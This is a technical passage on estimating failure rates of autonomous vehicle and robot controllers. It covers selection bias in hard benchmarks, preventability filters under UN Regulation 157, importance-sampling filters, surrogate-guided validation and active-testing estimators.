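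Only part of the fall in scores on Test14-hard comes from PDM-Closed's particular weaknesses. With replayed traffic, the recorded human's path scores 86 there and 94 on the random set, so the hard scenarios are somewhat harder for everyone. RasterModel, which contains no part of PDM-Closed, also falls by 20 points. The table doesn't show how much of each planner's fall comes from this shared difficulty and how much from the selection penalty, so a tester who wants an overall ranking should use the random set. *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* (2011), a study of general-purpose planning programs, also recommends random selection for showing general performance.

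### Chance failures and regression to the mean

A reference planner can also fail by chance, perhaps because the simulator or the planner is random. A test set built from the failures in a single run therefore includes scenarios the planner failed by chance as well as truly difficult ones. When the planner runs on the same set again, it will probably pass some of the scenarios it had failed by chance, so its failure rate tends to fall even if the planner hasn't improved. This effect is called regression to the mean.

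Suppose a reference planner fails 50% of the time in 100 difficult scenarios and 5% of the time in 900 easier ones, so its true failure rate is 9.5%. A tester runs the planner once through all 1,000 scenarios and keeps the ones it fails, about 50 difficult and 45 easier, as a hard set. On a second run through this set, the planner fails in about 25 of the difficult scenarios and 2 of the easier ones, or 29% of the set.

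We can compare the reference planner with two others that have the same true failure rate. The twin has the same failure probability as the reference planner in every scenario, but its failures are drawn independently. The rival also has 100 difficult scenarios, but all of them are among the 900 that are easy for the reference planner.

| Planner | Failure rate on all 1,000 | Failure rate on the 95 selected |
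|---|---|---|
| Reference, selection run | 9.5% | 100% |
| Reference, run again | 9.5% | 29% |
| Twin | 9.5% | 29% |
| Rival | 9.5% | 7% |

Rerunning the reference planner removes the penalty for bad luck (the fall from 100% to 29%) but not the penalty for its systematic weaknesses, which the twin shares. The rival does better on the selected set than on the full one because the selection leaves out most of the scenarios that are difficult for the rival.

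A second run helps only if it has fresh randomness. *NAVSIM* gives a deterministic planner the same scores every time, so rerunning the test does not remove the planner's unlucky failures. Those failures can disappear when a developer retrains the planner or changes it slightly. TransFuser, for instance, scored 83.3%, 84.0% and 84.4% in three versions that differed only in their random training seed. A team that tests each new version on the previous version's failures will therefore tend to see progress even when the true failure rate has not changed. To measure the change, the team should also run both versions on a new random sample.

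### Which collisions could a careful driver have prevented?

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive without driver input at up to 130 km/h on roads that separate opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians. Such a system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Lexploria's copy of the original text lists specific conditions under which the system must avoid a collision. When a slower vehicle cuts in, for example, one condition is that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In situations without a specific rule, the system must reduce the risks at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could.

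The current text has an annex of guidance on critical traffic scenarios, with two models of such a driver. In the simplest kind of model, the driver does nothing until a danger is apparent, takes a fixed time to react and then brakes fully. Suppose a slower car cuts in at distance d and keeps its speed, and the gap closes at speed v. With reaction time τ and braking deceleration b, the model driver avoids a collision if

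d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b)

The first term is how much the gap closes before braking starts, and the second is how much it closes during braking. For example, at a closing speed of 10 m/s and a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a driver with a reaction time of 1 second needs 16.7 metres, while a driver with a reaction time of 0.75 seconds needs 14.2 metres. A crash after a cut-in at 15 metres therefore counts as preventable only if the reference driver is the quicker one.

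Let h(x) be 1 if the model driver avoids a collision in scenario x and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the unpreventable scenarios gives

E[h f] / E[h]

This is the kept rate with h as the filter. It is unbiased if the tester wants the failure rate among preventable scenarios and reports it as such, but its value depends on the driver model. Suppose a controller crashes in 169 of 10,000 simulated cut-ins (1.69%), and three driver models differ only in reaction time.

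| Driver model | Preventable scenarios | Crashes among them | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 9,700 | 19 | 0.20% |
| Medium | 9,800 | 49 | 0.50% |
| Fast | 9,900 | 89 | 0.90% |

The denominator changes by only 2%, but the rate more than quadruples. A controller is most likely to crash in the borderline scenarios, so moving the border reclassifies many crashes.

According to *MORE* (2026) and *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the newer version of NAVSIM similarly gives a planner full marks on a criterion it violates if the recorded human also violated it in that scene. The scene stays in the average and the excused failure counts as a pass, so the effect resembles the skipped-as-pass rate. If the human left the road slightly, a planner that leaves it dangerously still receives full marks on that criterion.

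### For and against excusing unpreventable collisions

The argument for the filter is that it focuses the test on crashes that a manufacturer could reasonably have prevented, which is close to what a regulator has to assess. No controller can brake in time when a much slower car appears two metres ahead. If a scenario generator produces many such cases, the overall failure rate depends heavily on their number, so leaving them out makes the test fairer.

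However, the model driver is a poor guide to where a learned controller will fail. A neural network may misread its camera images, miss a lorry in plain view and hit it despite having plenty of distance to stop. The model driver cannot make this mistake because it does not use camera images. The conditional rate includes such a crash if the tester runs the scenario, but a tester who saves money by running only scenarios near the border of preventability will never run this one.

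A controller may also avoid collisions that the model driver can't, by reacting faster or by steering, but the conditional rate doesn't reflect this. In the example with the medium driver, the controller crashed in 120 of the 200 unpreventable scenarios. Another controller with the same 49 preventable crashes, but only 20 unpreventable ones, would have the same conditional rate of 0.50% but an overall rate of 0.69% instead of 1.69%. Regulation 157 doesn't exempt the extra crashes, because it also requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid.

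Which crashes the filter removes also depends on where the scenario starts. If testers cut their scenarios out of long drives, a controller that follows too closely will get into many situations in which even a perfect reaction comes too late. The filter would then exclude crashes that the controller's earlier driving made unavoidable. Regulation 157 requires anticipatory behaviour, but a filter applied only from the moment of danger can't measure it.

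The driver models are also questionable. In simulations of 38 near-crashes from everyday driving, both of the regulation's models behaved rather differently from the real drivers, and one generally braked later. A model that brakes too late is lenient because it classifies some crashes as unpreventable when people can prevent them. A better report would name the driver model and give preventable and unpreventable crashes separately, each divided by the full number of scenarios. Changing the model would then reclassify some crashes without changing the total.

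Regulation 157 is still in force in October 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists further amendments for a vote in March 2027. The UN's vehicle-rules forum approved a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, so the broader regulation can't take effect before late January 2027.

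The new regulation keeps the competent and careful human driver as its minimum standard, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. But manufacturers may not all apply that standard through a driver model. Under a British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), they would be asked to explain how they determine the required safety level, and could base their approach on either a reference driver or the system's behaviour. If manufacturers choose different reference drivers, their failure rates for preventable collisions will measure different things, even on identical scenarios.

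## A randomised filter trained on weaker agents

A learned predictor can screen scenarios without excluding any if its score sets the probability that each one is run. The tester then knows every scenario's selection probability and can correct the bias, which was impossible with the road-test selectors and the hard benchmarks. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues built such a filter at DeepMind for *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) and tested it on two learned controllers, a driver in the racing simulator TORCS and a simulated humanoid that fails when it falls.

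Their main difficulty was finding failures to train the predictor on, because a finished controller rarely fails. They used failures from earlier in the same controller's training, when it was weaker. Both controllers learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the simulator), which produces such failures anyway, so the training data required no extra simulation.

### From a score to an estimate

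Let g(x) be the predictor's score for scenario x, a number between 0 and 1 meant to approximate the true failure probability f(x). The algorithm also has an exponent, α, which the tester chooses.

1. Draw a scenario x from the target distribution and compute g(x).
2. Accept the scenario with probability g(x)^α. Otherwise discard it and return to step 1.
3. Simulate the accepted scenario. Record 1/g(x)^α if the controller fails and 0 if it passes.
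4. After n runs, average the recorded values and multiply by c, the mean of g(x)^α over the target distribution.

In one line, the estimate is

p̂ = c × (1/n) × Σ Yᵢ / g(xᵢ)^α

The first two steps, known as rejection sampling, make a randomised filter with s(x) = g(x)^α. The estimate weights each failure by 1/s(x), as before, and is unbiased even if the predictor is poor, provided the score is above zero wherever the controller can fail (the support condition).

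The tester can estimate c without running any simulations, by scoring a large batch of scenarios and averaging g(x)^α. If this batch is separate from the simulated runs, the two averages are independent, so their product is still unbiased.

### Why the square root is the best acceptance rule

If the starting conditions fully determined the outcome, the ideal filter would accept every scenario that fails and reject every one that passes. With a random simulator or controller, the best filter is less obvious because the same scenario can fail on one run and pass on the next.

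Suppose accepted scenarios have density q. Each run contributes w(x)Y to the estimate, where w(x) = π(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. Since Y is 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, and the mean square of a contribution is

E[(wY)²] = ∫ q (π/q)² f dx = ∫ π² f / q dx

The density q integrates to 1, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

∫ π² f / q dx ≥ (∫ π √f dx)² = (E[√f])²

The two sides are equal only when q is proportional to π√f. The best acceptance probability is therefore proportional to the square root of the failure probability, so α should be ½ if the predictor is perfect. The variance per run is then (E[√f])² − p², compared with p − p² for plain random sampling.

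If scenarios are accepted in proportion to f itself (α = 1), then q = πf/p, and the mean square is p multiplied by the share of scenarios that can fail. If every scenario has some chance of failure, however small, the variance is therefore exactly that of plain sampling.

Suppose 90% of a humanoid's starting poses are ordinary and lead to a fall in 0.01% of runs, 9% are awkward and lead to a fall in 1% of runs, and 1% are risky and lead to a fall in 25% of runs. The true failure rate is then 0.349%. The table gives the expected results of 1,000 runs with a perfect predictor and a known c.

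| | Plain sampling (α = 0) | Square root (α = ½) | Proportional (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs from ordinary poses | 900 | 391 | 26 |
| Runs from awkward poses | 90 | 391 | 258 |
| Runs from risky poses | 10 | 217 | 716 |
| Failures observed | 3.5 | 58 | 182 |
| Scenarios drawn per run | 1 | 43 | 287 |
| Relative error of the estimate | 53% | 21% | 53% |

With α = 1, the tester sees three times as many failures as with the square root, but the estimate is no better than one from plain sampling. The filter runs so few ordinary poses that one fall from such a pose would add 3.5 percentage points to the estimate, which is ten times the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 6,700 runs to match the 1,000 runs with the square root.

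If every scenario has the same failure probability, (E[√f])² equals p, so even the best filter has no advantage over plain sampling. Filtering by starting conditions helps only if those conditions largely determine whether the controller fails.

### What the filter saved in 2018

Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. They also compared how many runs each method needed to find a single failure.

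| | TORCS driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs needed for the estimate | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Filtered runs needed for the estimate | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction in runs | 15-fold | 34-fold |
| Reduction in median cost of finding one failure | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |

A factor of three is a loose standard, since an estimate of 1% could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.33% to 3%. A plain random sample needs about five expected failures to meet it. The run counts therefore imply that the driver failed roughly once in 2,300 runs and the humanoid roughly once in 110,000.

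The researchers obtained reference failure rates without relying on the predictor, using plain random testing with samples of 5 million and 20 million runs. At the failure rates just given, even the smaller sample would give either rate with a relative error of at most about 15%, which is accurate enough to assess a threefold difference. Few teams with a slow simulator could repeat this check, because 5 million one-minute runs would take a single machine more than nine years.

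The filter saved far more in searching for a failure than in estimating the failure rate. When searching, a tester can score many scenarios and run only the highest-scoring one, so the predictor only has to be right about its top choices. An estimate of the rate also has to account for failures with middling and low scores. The saving in searching is therefore a poor guide to how much a filter would save in estimating the rate.

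These savings are for two controllers from 2018. Whether a filter would do as well on a current driving or robot policy depends on how well someone can predict that policy's failures before the run.

### Do earlier versions fail in the same ways?

The method assumes that the finished controller's failures resemble those of its earlier versions. This is plausible when some scenarios are harder than others. For example, a humanoid that used to fall when it started off balance may still be most likely to fall then. But Uesato and colleagues found that robustness did not improve steadily during training. A later version can be less robust than an earlier one, so training can introduce failures as well as remove them.

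Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, tested the assumption more directly. They trained controllers for three tasks: parking a car, making a humanoid walk, and driving a small car by camera. Each controller had succeeded in its last 100 training episodes. For each task, they trained a classifier on the scenarios that the controller had passed or failed during training, excluding the earliest episodes, in which a controller acts almost at random and fails almost everywhere.

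The classifiers missed most failures. Their recall (the share of failures they recognised) was 17% for parking, 48% for the humanoid and 12% for driving. Their precision (the share of predicted failures that were real) was 24%, 62% and 25%, in the same order. Biagiola and Tonella chose the classifiers for precision, which suits a search for failures, and classifiers with other settings might have recognised more failures. The test data also came from the controllers' training, so these figures measure how well the classifiers predicted the failures of weaker versions. The failures of the finished controllers are probably harder to predict.

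They then used the search method of Uesato and colleagues on the finished controllers, running the highest-scoring scenario from each of 100 large random batches. On average, this found about 13 failures for parking, 1 for the humanoid and 5 for driving, compared with about 1 for each task when they chose 100 scenarios at random. The gains could not have matched the 3,100-fold one from 2018, because these controllers failed in about 1% of random scenarios, which limits any method to about a 100-fold improvement over random choice. The humanoid result is still concerning because the gain, though statistically significant, was too small to show in the rounded averages, even though this classifier had the best precision and recall and Uesato and colleagues had their largest gain on the same type of task.

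Rerunning old failures also gave mixed results. When Biagiola and Tonella reran training scenarios in which weaker versions of the controllers had failed, the finished controllers failed 31 times for parking, 13 times for driving and once for the humanoid. In a second set of experiments with easier training conditions, the counts were 1 for parking, 1 for the humanoid and 2 for driving, which was little or no better than random choice. One reason is that a controller makes random moves during training to explore, so some early failures come from an unlucky move rather than a difficult scenario.

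Biagiola and Tonella conclude that failures during training are informative about the finished controller, because searches guided by the classifiers found significantly more failures than random choice in all three tasks. Their own search method, which repeatedly alters a scenario to raise its score, found up to 4 failures per 100 scenarios for the humanoid. They did not estimate failure rates, and missed failures matter much more for estimating rates than for finding failures.

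Much of the more recent research on learned robot policies focuses on predicting failures during a run instead of before it. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on failures and on successes) of about 76% in simulation. The method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) detected 91% of failures. These detectors can stop a robot or cut a simulation short, but they can't be used to decide whether to start the simulation, because they need observations from the run.

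*FIERCE* (2026) gives some idea of how much a detector's success depends on those observations. On robot tasks absent from its training data, its detector scored a failed run higher than a successful one 82% of the time when given the whole run, and 69% when given only the first half. Guessing would give 50%. A filter given only the starting conditions would probably do worse still. If much of the evidence of a coming failure appears only during the run, failure probabilities differ less between starting conditions, and a filter improves less on plain sampling.

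### When a dangerous scenario has a score near zero

If a finished controller has a weakness that its earlier versions did not have, the predictor may score the affected scenarios close to zero, and the filter will almost never select them. The estimate is still unbiased, but only because in rare campaigns one of these scenarios is run and receives a very large weight.

Suppose the humanoid in the earlier example now always falls from another 1% of starting poses, which used to be ordinary. The true failure rate is now about 1.35%. The predictor gives these poses a score of one in 100 million, so with α = ½ the filter accepts them with a probability of one in 10,000. In 1,000 runs, the expected number that start from these poses is 0.04.

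In about 22 campaigns out of 23, the tester never sees the new weakness and reports a failure rate of about 0.35%, a quarter of the true rate. In the remaining campaign, the tester runs one of the dangerous poses and the controller falls. That fall has a weight of about 230, so it alone adds 23 percentage points to the estimate. The average over all 23 campaigns is close to 1.35%, in line with the theory, but a tester normally runs only one campaign and will usually get an estimate far too low.

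The tester can't detect the problem from the data of a typical campaign. The relative error calculated from the runs is still about 21%, because the calculation uses only observed failures. Doubling the number of runs would reduce the reported error, but the chance of encountering the new weakness would still be below 10%.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which neural networks were trained to imitate a physics simulator from 10,000 recorded moments of a four-legged robot walking, none of which was a fall. The researchers then trained walking policies inside these networks. The simplest networks predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in the physics simulator. The networks replaced a simulator rather than filtering scenarios, but a filter trained only on successful runs would have the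 same defect. A low score can mean either that the scenario is safe or that the training data contained no failures like it.

### Reusing a filter after the controller changes

Developers who often retrain a controller may want to keep using the previous version's filter. The estimate for the new version is still unbiased as long as the support condition holds, because the tester knows the acceptance probabilities and runs the new version itself. But the filter's scores describe the old version and can go out of date quickly. When Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on the failures they had found, all three controllers learned to handle them, but an old filter would still favour those scenarios.

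Outdated high scores do little harm. Suppose an update fixes the humanoid's risky poses, so it now falls from them only once in 10,000 runs. With the old filter, 217 of every 1,000 runs still go to these poses, but the tester needs only about a quarter more runs than with an up-to-date filter. Outdated low scores are much worse. If the update breaks something that used to work, which is the kind of fault a tester most wants to catch after an update, the affected scenarios have low scores because the old version handled them well. The estimate will then usually be too low, as in the previous example.

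One response is to give the predictor information about the current controller. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue that a driving policy's past performance often doesn't reflect its current ability, because the policy changes rapidly during training. Their predictor receives the scenario and a "behavioral fingerprint", a numerical summary of the current policy, and estimates the chance of success before the simulation starts. They use it to choose training scenarios. Together with a new scenario generator, it reduced training steps by up to 40.6%. This is evidence of faster training, but estimating a failure rate requires a predictor that doesn't assign a low probability of failure to scenarios that produce new failures.

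The other response is to collect new examples after each update. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) do this in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* for a four-legged walking robot and a simulated robot arm, over 6 and 17 rounds of training respectively. Their predictor learns from the current policy's successes and failures, and they use its scores to help choose scenarios for the next round. They report fewer failures after training, but they did not measure the effect of updating the predictor separately from the rest of the method, so it is unclear how much accuracy a tester would lose by keeping an old predictor.

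Like Uesato and colleagues, He and colleagues use weighted failure rates. They describe their predictor's output as a ranking of scenarios by risk, not a calibrated probability. The lack of calibration doesn't bias the estimated failure rate, because the weights use the recorded selection probabilities, but inaccurate scores make the estimate less precise. He and colleagues mix guided selection with some plain random sampling so that no scenario has a selection probability of zero.

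One of their experiments shows how imprecise estimates from a small weighted sample can be. A physical robot arm had to pick up a banana and put it down elsewhere, and the predictor had learned from only 99 labelled attempts. Over 50 weighted trials, the estimated failure rate was 11.15% for the original policy and 3.72% for the final system. The trials had an effective sample size of about 12. Twelve equally weighted trials would contain, on average, about one failure at the first rate and fewer than one at the second. The effective sample size may understate the precision here, but He and colleagues also call the estimates imprecise. All the policies faced the same scenes, which makes the comparison fairer, but a selection that suits one policy may suit another less well.

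### Raising the low scores

Uesato and colleagues recognise that their estimate can be too low when the predictor misses a type of failure. They first suggest using predictors that tend to overestimate the risk. To help, the overestimates must raise low scores by a larger factor than high ones. Doubling every score leaves the mix of accepted scenarios unchanged and only reduces the number of discarded draws. A minimum score works better. In the example with the new weakness, a minimum of one in 10,000 would increase the expected number of runs per 1,000 that use the dangerous poses from 0.04 to about 4. This would have almost no drawback, because the ordinary poses already have that score. A smaller α also reduces the gap between high and low scores, but it leads to more runs on scenarios that the controller nearly always passes.

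They also suggest giving higher scores to scenarios that differ from the predictor's training data. This should help with a strange road or an unusual pose that no earlier version encountered. It helps less after an update, because a scenario very similar to the training data can cause a new failure and still not get a higher score.

Running some scenarios that are predicted to be safe provides more direct evidence. Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* when moving from simulation to real robots, a larger change than most software updates. Predictors based only on simulation found real failures with 11% accuracy for a learned policy that pushes a block and 36% for a conventional controller that steers a model racing car. After the researchers ran the real robots in conditions labelled safe and updated the predictors with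 the results, accuracy rose to 89% and 100% respectively. The study covered only two systems and aimed to find failures, not estimate their rate, but it shows that runs with low predicted risk can reveal a failure type that the predictor has missed.

As a last safeguard, Uesato and colleagues propose running a plain random test alongside the filtered one. The random test doesn't use the predictor, so it can expose a large underestimate whatever the cause. But when failures are rare, it needs many runs. Suppose the humanoid's true failure rate were ten times the one in 110,000 implied by the 2018 results. A tester would need about 33,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, more than twice the 15,000 runs in the filtered test. For the driver, about 700 random runs would give the same chance of exposing a tenfold underestimate, roughly as many as in the filtered test.

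## Choosing each simulation from earlier results

Most of the filters described so far were trained on old runs before testing began and then stayed the same. A tester can also update the filter during the campaign, so each result helps choose the next scenario. This can map a controller's failures in a few hundred runs. But each scenario's selection probability then depends on earlier results, which makes the failure rate harder to estimate.

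### A surrogate for a runway detector

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's forward camera. An autonomous aircraft would use the network's output to estimate its position during landing. Each scenario specifies the angle of the approach (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). The flight simulator X-Plane turns each scenario into an image, and the network fails if it does not detect the runway. Under the target distribution, most angles are close to 3 degrees, and short distances are more likely than long ones.

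The method relies on a surrogate, a fast model that predicts the result of a simulation without running it. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which bases its predictions on the scenarios already tested and gives nearby ones more weight than distant ones. Each prediction has a standard deviation, which is small close to a tested scenario and grows with distance. A logistic function converts the prediction into a failure probability, which approaches 0.5 far from any tested scenario.

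In each round, the method runs three new scenarios and refits the surrogate to all the results:

- a scenario with a very uncertain prediction
- a scenario near the predicted boundary between passing and failing, where the failure probability is about 0.5
- a scenario drawn at random from the region of predicted failures, with likely scenarios favoured

Among uncertain and boundary scenarios, the search also favours likely ones at first, but it gradually spreads to unlikely conditions as this preference fades.

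The detector failed 571 times in 999 runs, which were spread over 333 rounds. Moss and colleagues report a failure probability of 0.58%. At that rate, a random sample of 999 runs would contain about six failures. They wrote in 2023 that this work was supplementing the US certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

### Three numbers from one campaign

The detector failed in 57.2% of its runs, about a hundred times the reported failure probability. An artificial problem with two square failure regions shows how much the selection rules can change this fraction. Moss and colleagues used 90 runs on it with different rules and compared the surrogate's failure probability with the exact answer.

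| Scenarios selected | Runs that failed | Relative error of the surrogate's failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain ones only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary ones only | 41% | 94% |
| Predicted failures only | 71% | 22% |
| All three kinds | 30% | 4% |

The fraction of failed runs varies from 4% to 71%, although the failure regions are the same in every row. The fraction therefore has no fixed meaning, and a high value doesn't indicate a good surrogate.

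The reported 0.58% comes from the surrogate. Moss and colleagues lay a grid of 500 by 500 scenarios over the two inputs and let the surrogate label each one as a pass or a failure. They then add up the target probability of the predicted failures and divide by the total for the grid. They call this importance sampling, and the weights do correct for the even spacing of the grid. But they can't correct a wrong label, because the detector never sees the grid scenarios. If the detector always gives the same result for the same scenario, the error is

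surrogate's probability − p = P(predicted failure, actual pass) − P(predicted pass, actual failure)

A finer grid doesn't reduce either term. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), which also estimates a model's average error from a surrogate's predictions.

The tester could get a third estimate by no longer updating the surrogate, using it to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling, and running the detector on new samples from that distribution. This estimate is unbiased if the support condition holds, even if the surrogate is wrong. Moss and colleagues don't report such an estimate for the runway detector.

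Such an estimate could require few runs. Suppose the tester draws 90% of the new scenarios from the region of predicted failures and 10% from the target distribution. If the surrogate is right, 100 new runs give a relative error of about 3%, while plain sampling would need about 150,000 runs to match that. But if the surrogate has missed a failure region that has a probability of 0.2% under the target distribution, the ten or so plain draws have only a 2% chance of reaching it. As with the DeepMind filter, the estimate would then usually be too low, at about 0.58% instead of 0.78%, even though it is unbiased.

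The published comparisons don't settle how accurate the 0.58% estimate is. Moss and colleagues tested their method on three artificial problems with known answers, where it needed far fewer runs than plain random sampling or population Monte Carlo, which repeatedly adjusts a set of proposals. They also fitted the same surrogate to 999 scenarios chosen at random or in regular patterns. On two of the problems, these alternatives had errors of 17% to 58%, while the method's own selection rules had errors below 1%. On the third, a regular grid was nearly as good. They didn't try these alternatives on the runway detector.

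The runway estimate settled after just over 400 runs, but this shows only that further runs had stopped changing the surrogate's estimate. A rough independent check using plain random runs would be practical. If 999 such runs contained six failures, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be about 0.2% to 1.3%.

### When the same runs guide the search and estimate the rate

New runs cost money, so testers may prefer to weight the runs they already have. Weighting those runs can add bias, because their results helped determine the proposal.

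Suppose a controller always fails on wet bends, which make up 10% of scenarios, and passes everywhere else, so its true failure rate is 10%. A tester draws one scenario from the target distribution. If the controller passes, the tester draws the second scenario in the same way. If it fails, the tester raises the probability of a wet bend to 50% for the second run.

A tester can weight both runs by dividing the target probability by the average of the two proposal probabilities. After a first failure, the average probability of a wet bend is 30%, so each failure has a weight of 0.1/0.3, or one third. After a first pass, the weight is 1. Alternatively, the tester can weight each run using only the proposal it was drawn from.

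| First run | Chance | Average estimate with pooled weights | Average estimate with step-by-step weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 10% | 25% | 55% |
| Passes | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Average over both cases | | 7% | 10% |

Pooled weights give 7% on average instead of 10% because a first failure changes the second proposal in a way that reduces that failure's weight. If the proposals were fixed in advance, pooled weights would be unbiased and usually more precise. *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2009) combined pooled weights with proposals updated using all past runs, but left open whether the estimate converges to the right answer. *Consistency of the Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (2012) proved that it does for a modified version of the method. The proof concerns very large samples, so it doesn't rule out bias in a campaign of a few hundred runs.

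Step-by-step weights avoid the bias at any sample size. Once the earlier results are known, the proposal for the next run is fixed, so that run is an ordinary importance sampling draw with an expected contribution of p. The average over a number of runs fixed in advance therefore also has expected value p. However, each proposal must meet the support condition on its own. In Bayesian Safety Validation, the rule that draws only from predicted failures does not meet it unless the surrogate's predictions include every actual failure.

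However, a poor early proposal can produce a few very large weights that dominate the estimate. Thijssen and Kappen (2018), in *Consistent Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling and Controlled Diffusions*, suggest leaving out the early runs. The tester should decide in advance how many to leave out, for example the first half, because the paper's proof that the estimate converges does not apply if the tester chooses the cut-off after looking at the weights.

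Fresh runs also solve the problem. For a related family of methods, *Unbiased and Consistent Nested Sampling via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2018) describes running the adaptive procedure once, saving its settings, and then running it again with those settings fixed. In the wet-bend example, the second run alone, weighted by its own proposal, gives 10% on average whether the first run passed or failed. However, the runs used for learning don't count towards the estimate.

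### Choosing from a fixed pool

A tester with a fixed pool of scenarios, such as a suite of road tests, normally runs each one at most once. Ordinary importance weights are then wrong even if the tester knows every selection probability, because the pool shrinks with each run. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that correct for this. Their levelled unbiased risk estimator, applied to a failure rate, is

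p̂ = (1/M) × Σ vₘ Yₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1 )

Here N is the number of scenarios in the pool, M is the number the tester will run, and m is a run's position in the sequence. Yₘ is 1 if run m failed and 0 otherwise, and qₘ is the probability with which the tester picked that run's scenario at that step.

Before step m, N − m + 1 scenarios remain, so a uniformly random pick would select each with probability 1/(N − m + 1). The term 1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) is the ratio of this probability to the actual one, qₘ. If the chosen scenario was twice as likely to be picked as it would be at random, the term is ½. If every pick is uniformly random, the term is always 1, so the bracket is zero, each weight is 1 and the estimate is the ordinary failure rate.

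The factor (N − M)/(N − m) makes the correction weaker for early runs and rises to 1 for the last. This levels the weights so that they average 1 at every position in the sequence. A simpler unbiased estimator in the same paper gives early runs more weight than late ones even when every pick is random.

Suppose only A fails in a pool of four scenarios, A to D, so the true failure rate is 25%. The tester runs two of them. The first pick is A with a probability of 40% and each of the others with 20%, and the second pick keeps the same proportions among the remaining three. If A comes first, its weight is 1 + (2/3) × (1/(4 × 0.4) − 1) = 0.75, and the estimate is 0.75/2, or 37.5%. If A comes second, the tester picked it from three scenarios with a probability of 50%, so its weight is 1/(3 × 0.5) = 0.67, and the estimate is 33.3%.

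| Outcome | Chance | Kept rate | Ordinary weights, 1/(N qₘ) | Levelled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runs first | 40% | 50% | 31.3% | 37.5% |
| A runs second | 30% | 50% | 25% | 33.3% |
| A doesn't run | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 35% | 20% | 25% |

The kept rate is too high because the tester favours A. Ordinary weights make the rate too low because, once A has run, the second run represents a pool without A. Levelled weights give the right rate on average, even if the tester changes the probabilities after seeing the first result. For example, raising A's chance in the second step from 50% to 80% makes the tester find A more often but reduces A's weight to compensate.

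The support condition applies at every step, and a rule that always picks the highest-scoring scenario usually violates it. If the tester permanently excludes some scenarios, the estimate in effect counts them as passes. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a scenario at random with some small probability and following the rule otherwise.

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) used this estimator to evaluate image classifiers, where the aim is to label fewer images rather than run fewer simulations. A surrogate predicts the classifier's error on each unlabelled image. Images with larger predicted errors are more likely to be labelled, but every image has at least a minimum probability of being chosen. For the same precision, the method needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on two simpler data sets and about half as many on a harder one. Without the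 estimator's weights, the method clearly overestimated the classifier's error.

The choice of surrogate made a large difference. For a network trained on only 250 images, selecting images by the network's own uncertainty was worse than selecting at random. A random forest, a much simpler model, was the best surrogate. Kossen and colleagues say it did best because it made different mistakes from the network and so could find the network's errors. A tester who predicts a controller's failures from the controller's own confidence may run into the same problem.

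Ashouritaklimi and colleagues add a way to use a surrogate's predictions without inheriting their errors. Let ŷᵢ be the prediction for scenario i and ȳ the average prediction over the whole pool. They apply the levelled weights to

Yᵢ − λ(ŷᵢ − ȳ)

instead of Yᵢ. The subtracted term averages zero over the pool, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. If the predictions are good, it also varies less. Estimating λ from the same runs introduces a bias that disappears only in large samples.

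### A method that reuses every run

In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) use the same runs to train the surrogate, build the proposal and estimate the failure probability. The surrogate is a Gaussian process that predicts a continuous quantity, such as how far a beam bends beyond its limit, rather than pass or fail. Each round draws scenarios mainly from where the surrogate predicts failure and partly from the target distribution. The estimate uses pooled weights for all the runs.

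They tested the method on two mathematical functions, each with two failure thresholds, and on formulas for a loaded beam and a twisted shaft.

| Test problem | Inputs | Reference failure probability | Runs until the estimate was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbie function, lower threshold | 2 | 1 in 500 | about 100 |
| Herbie function, higher threshold | 2 | 1 in 11,000 | about 200 |
| Four-branch function, lower threshold | 2 | 1 in 43 | a few hundred |
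| Four-branch function, higher threshold | 2 | 1 in 1,400 | a few hundred |
| Cantilever beam | 4 | 1 in 2,900 | about 75 |
| Solid shaft | 5 | 1 in 210,000 | under 100 |

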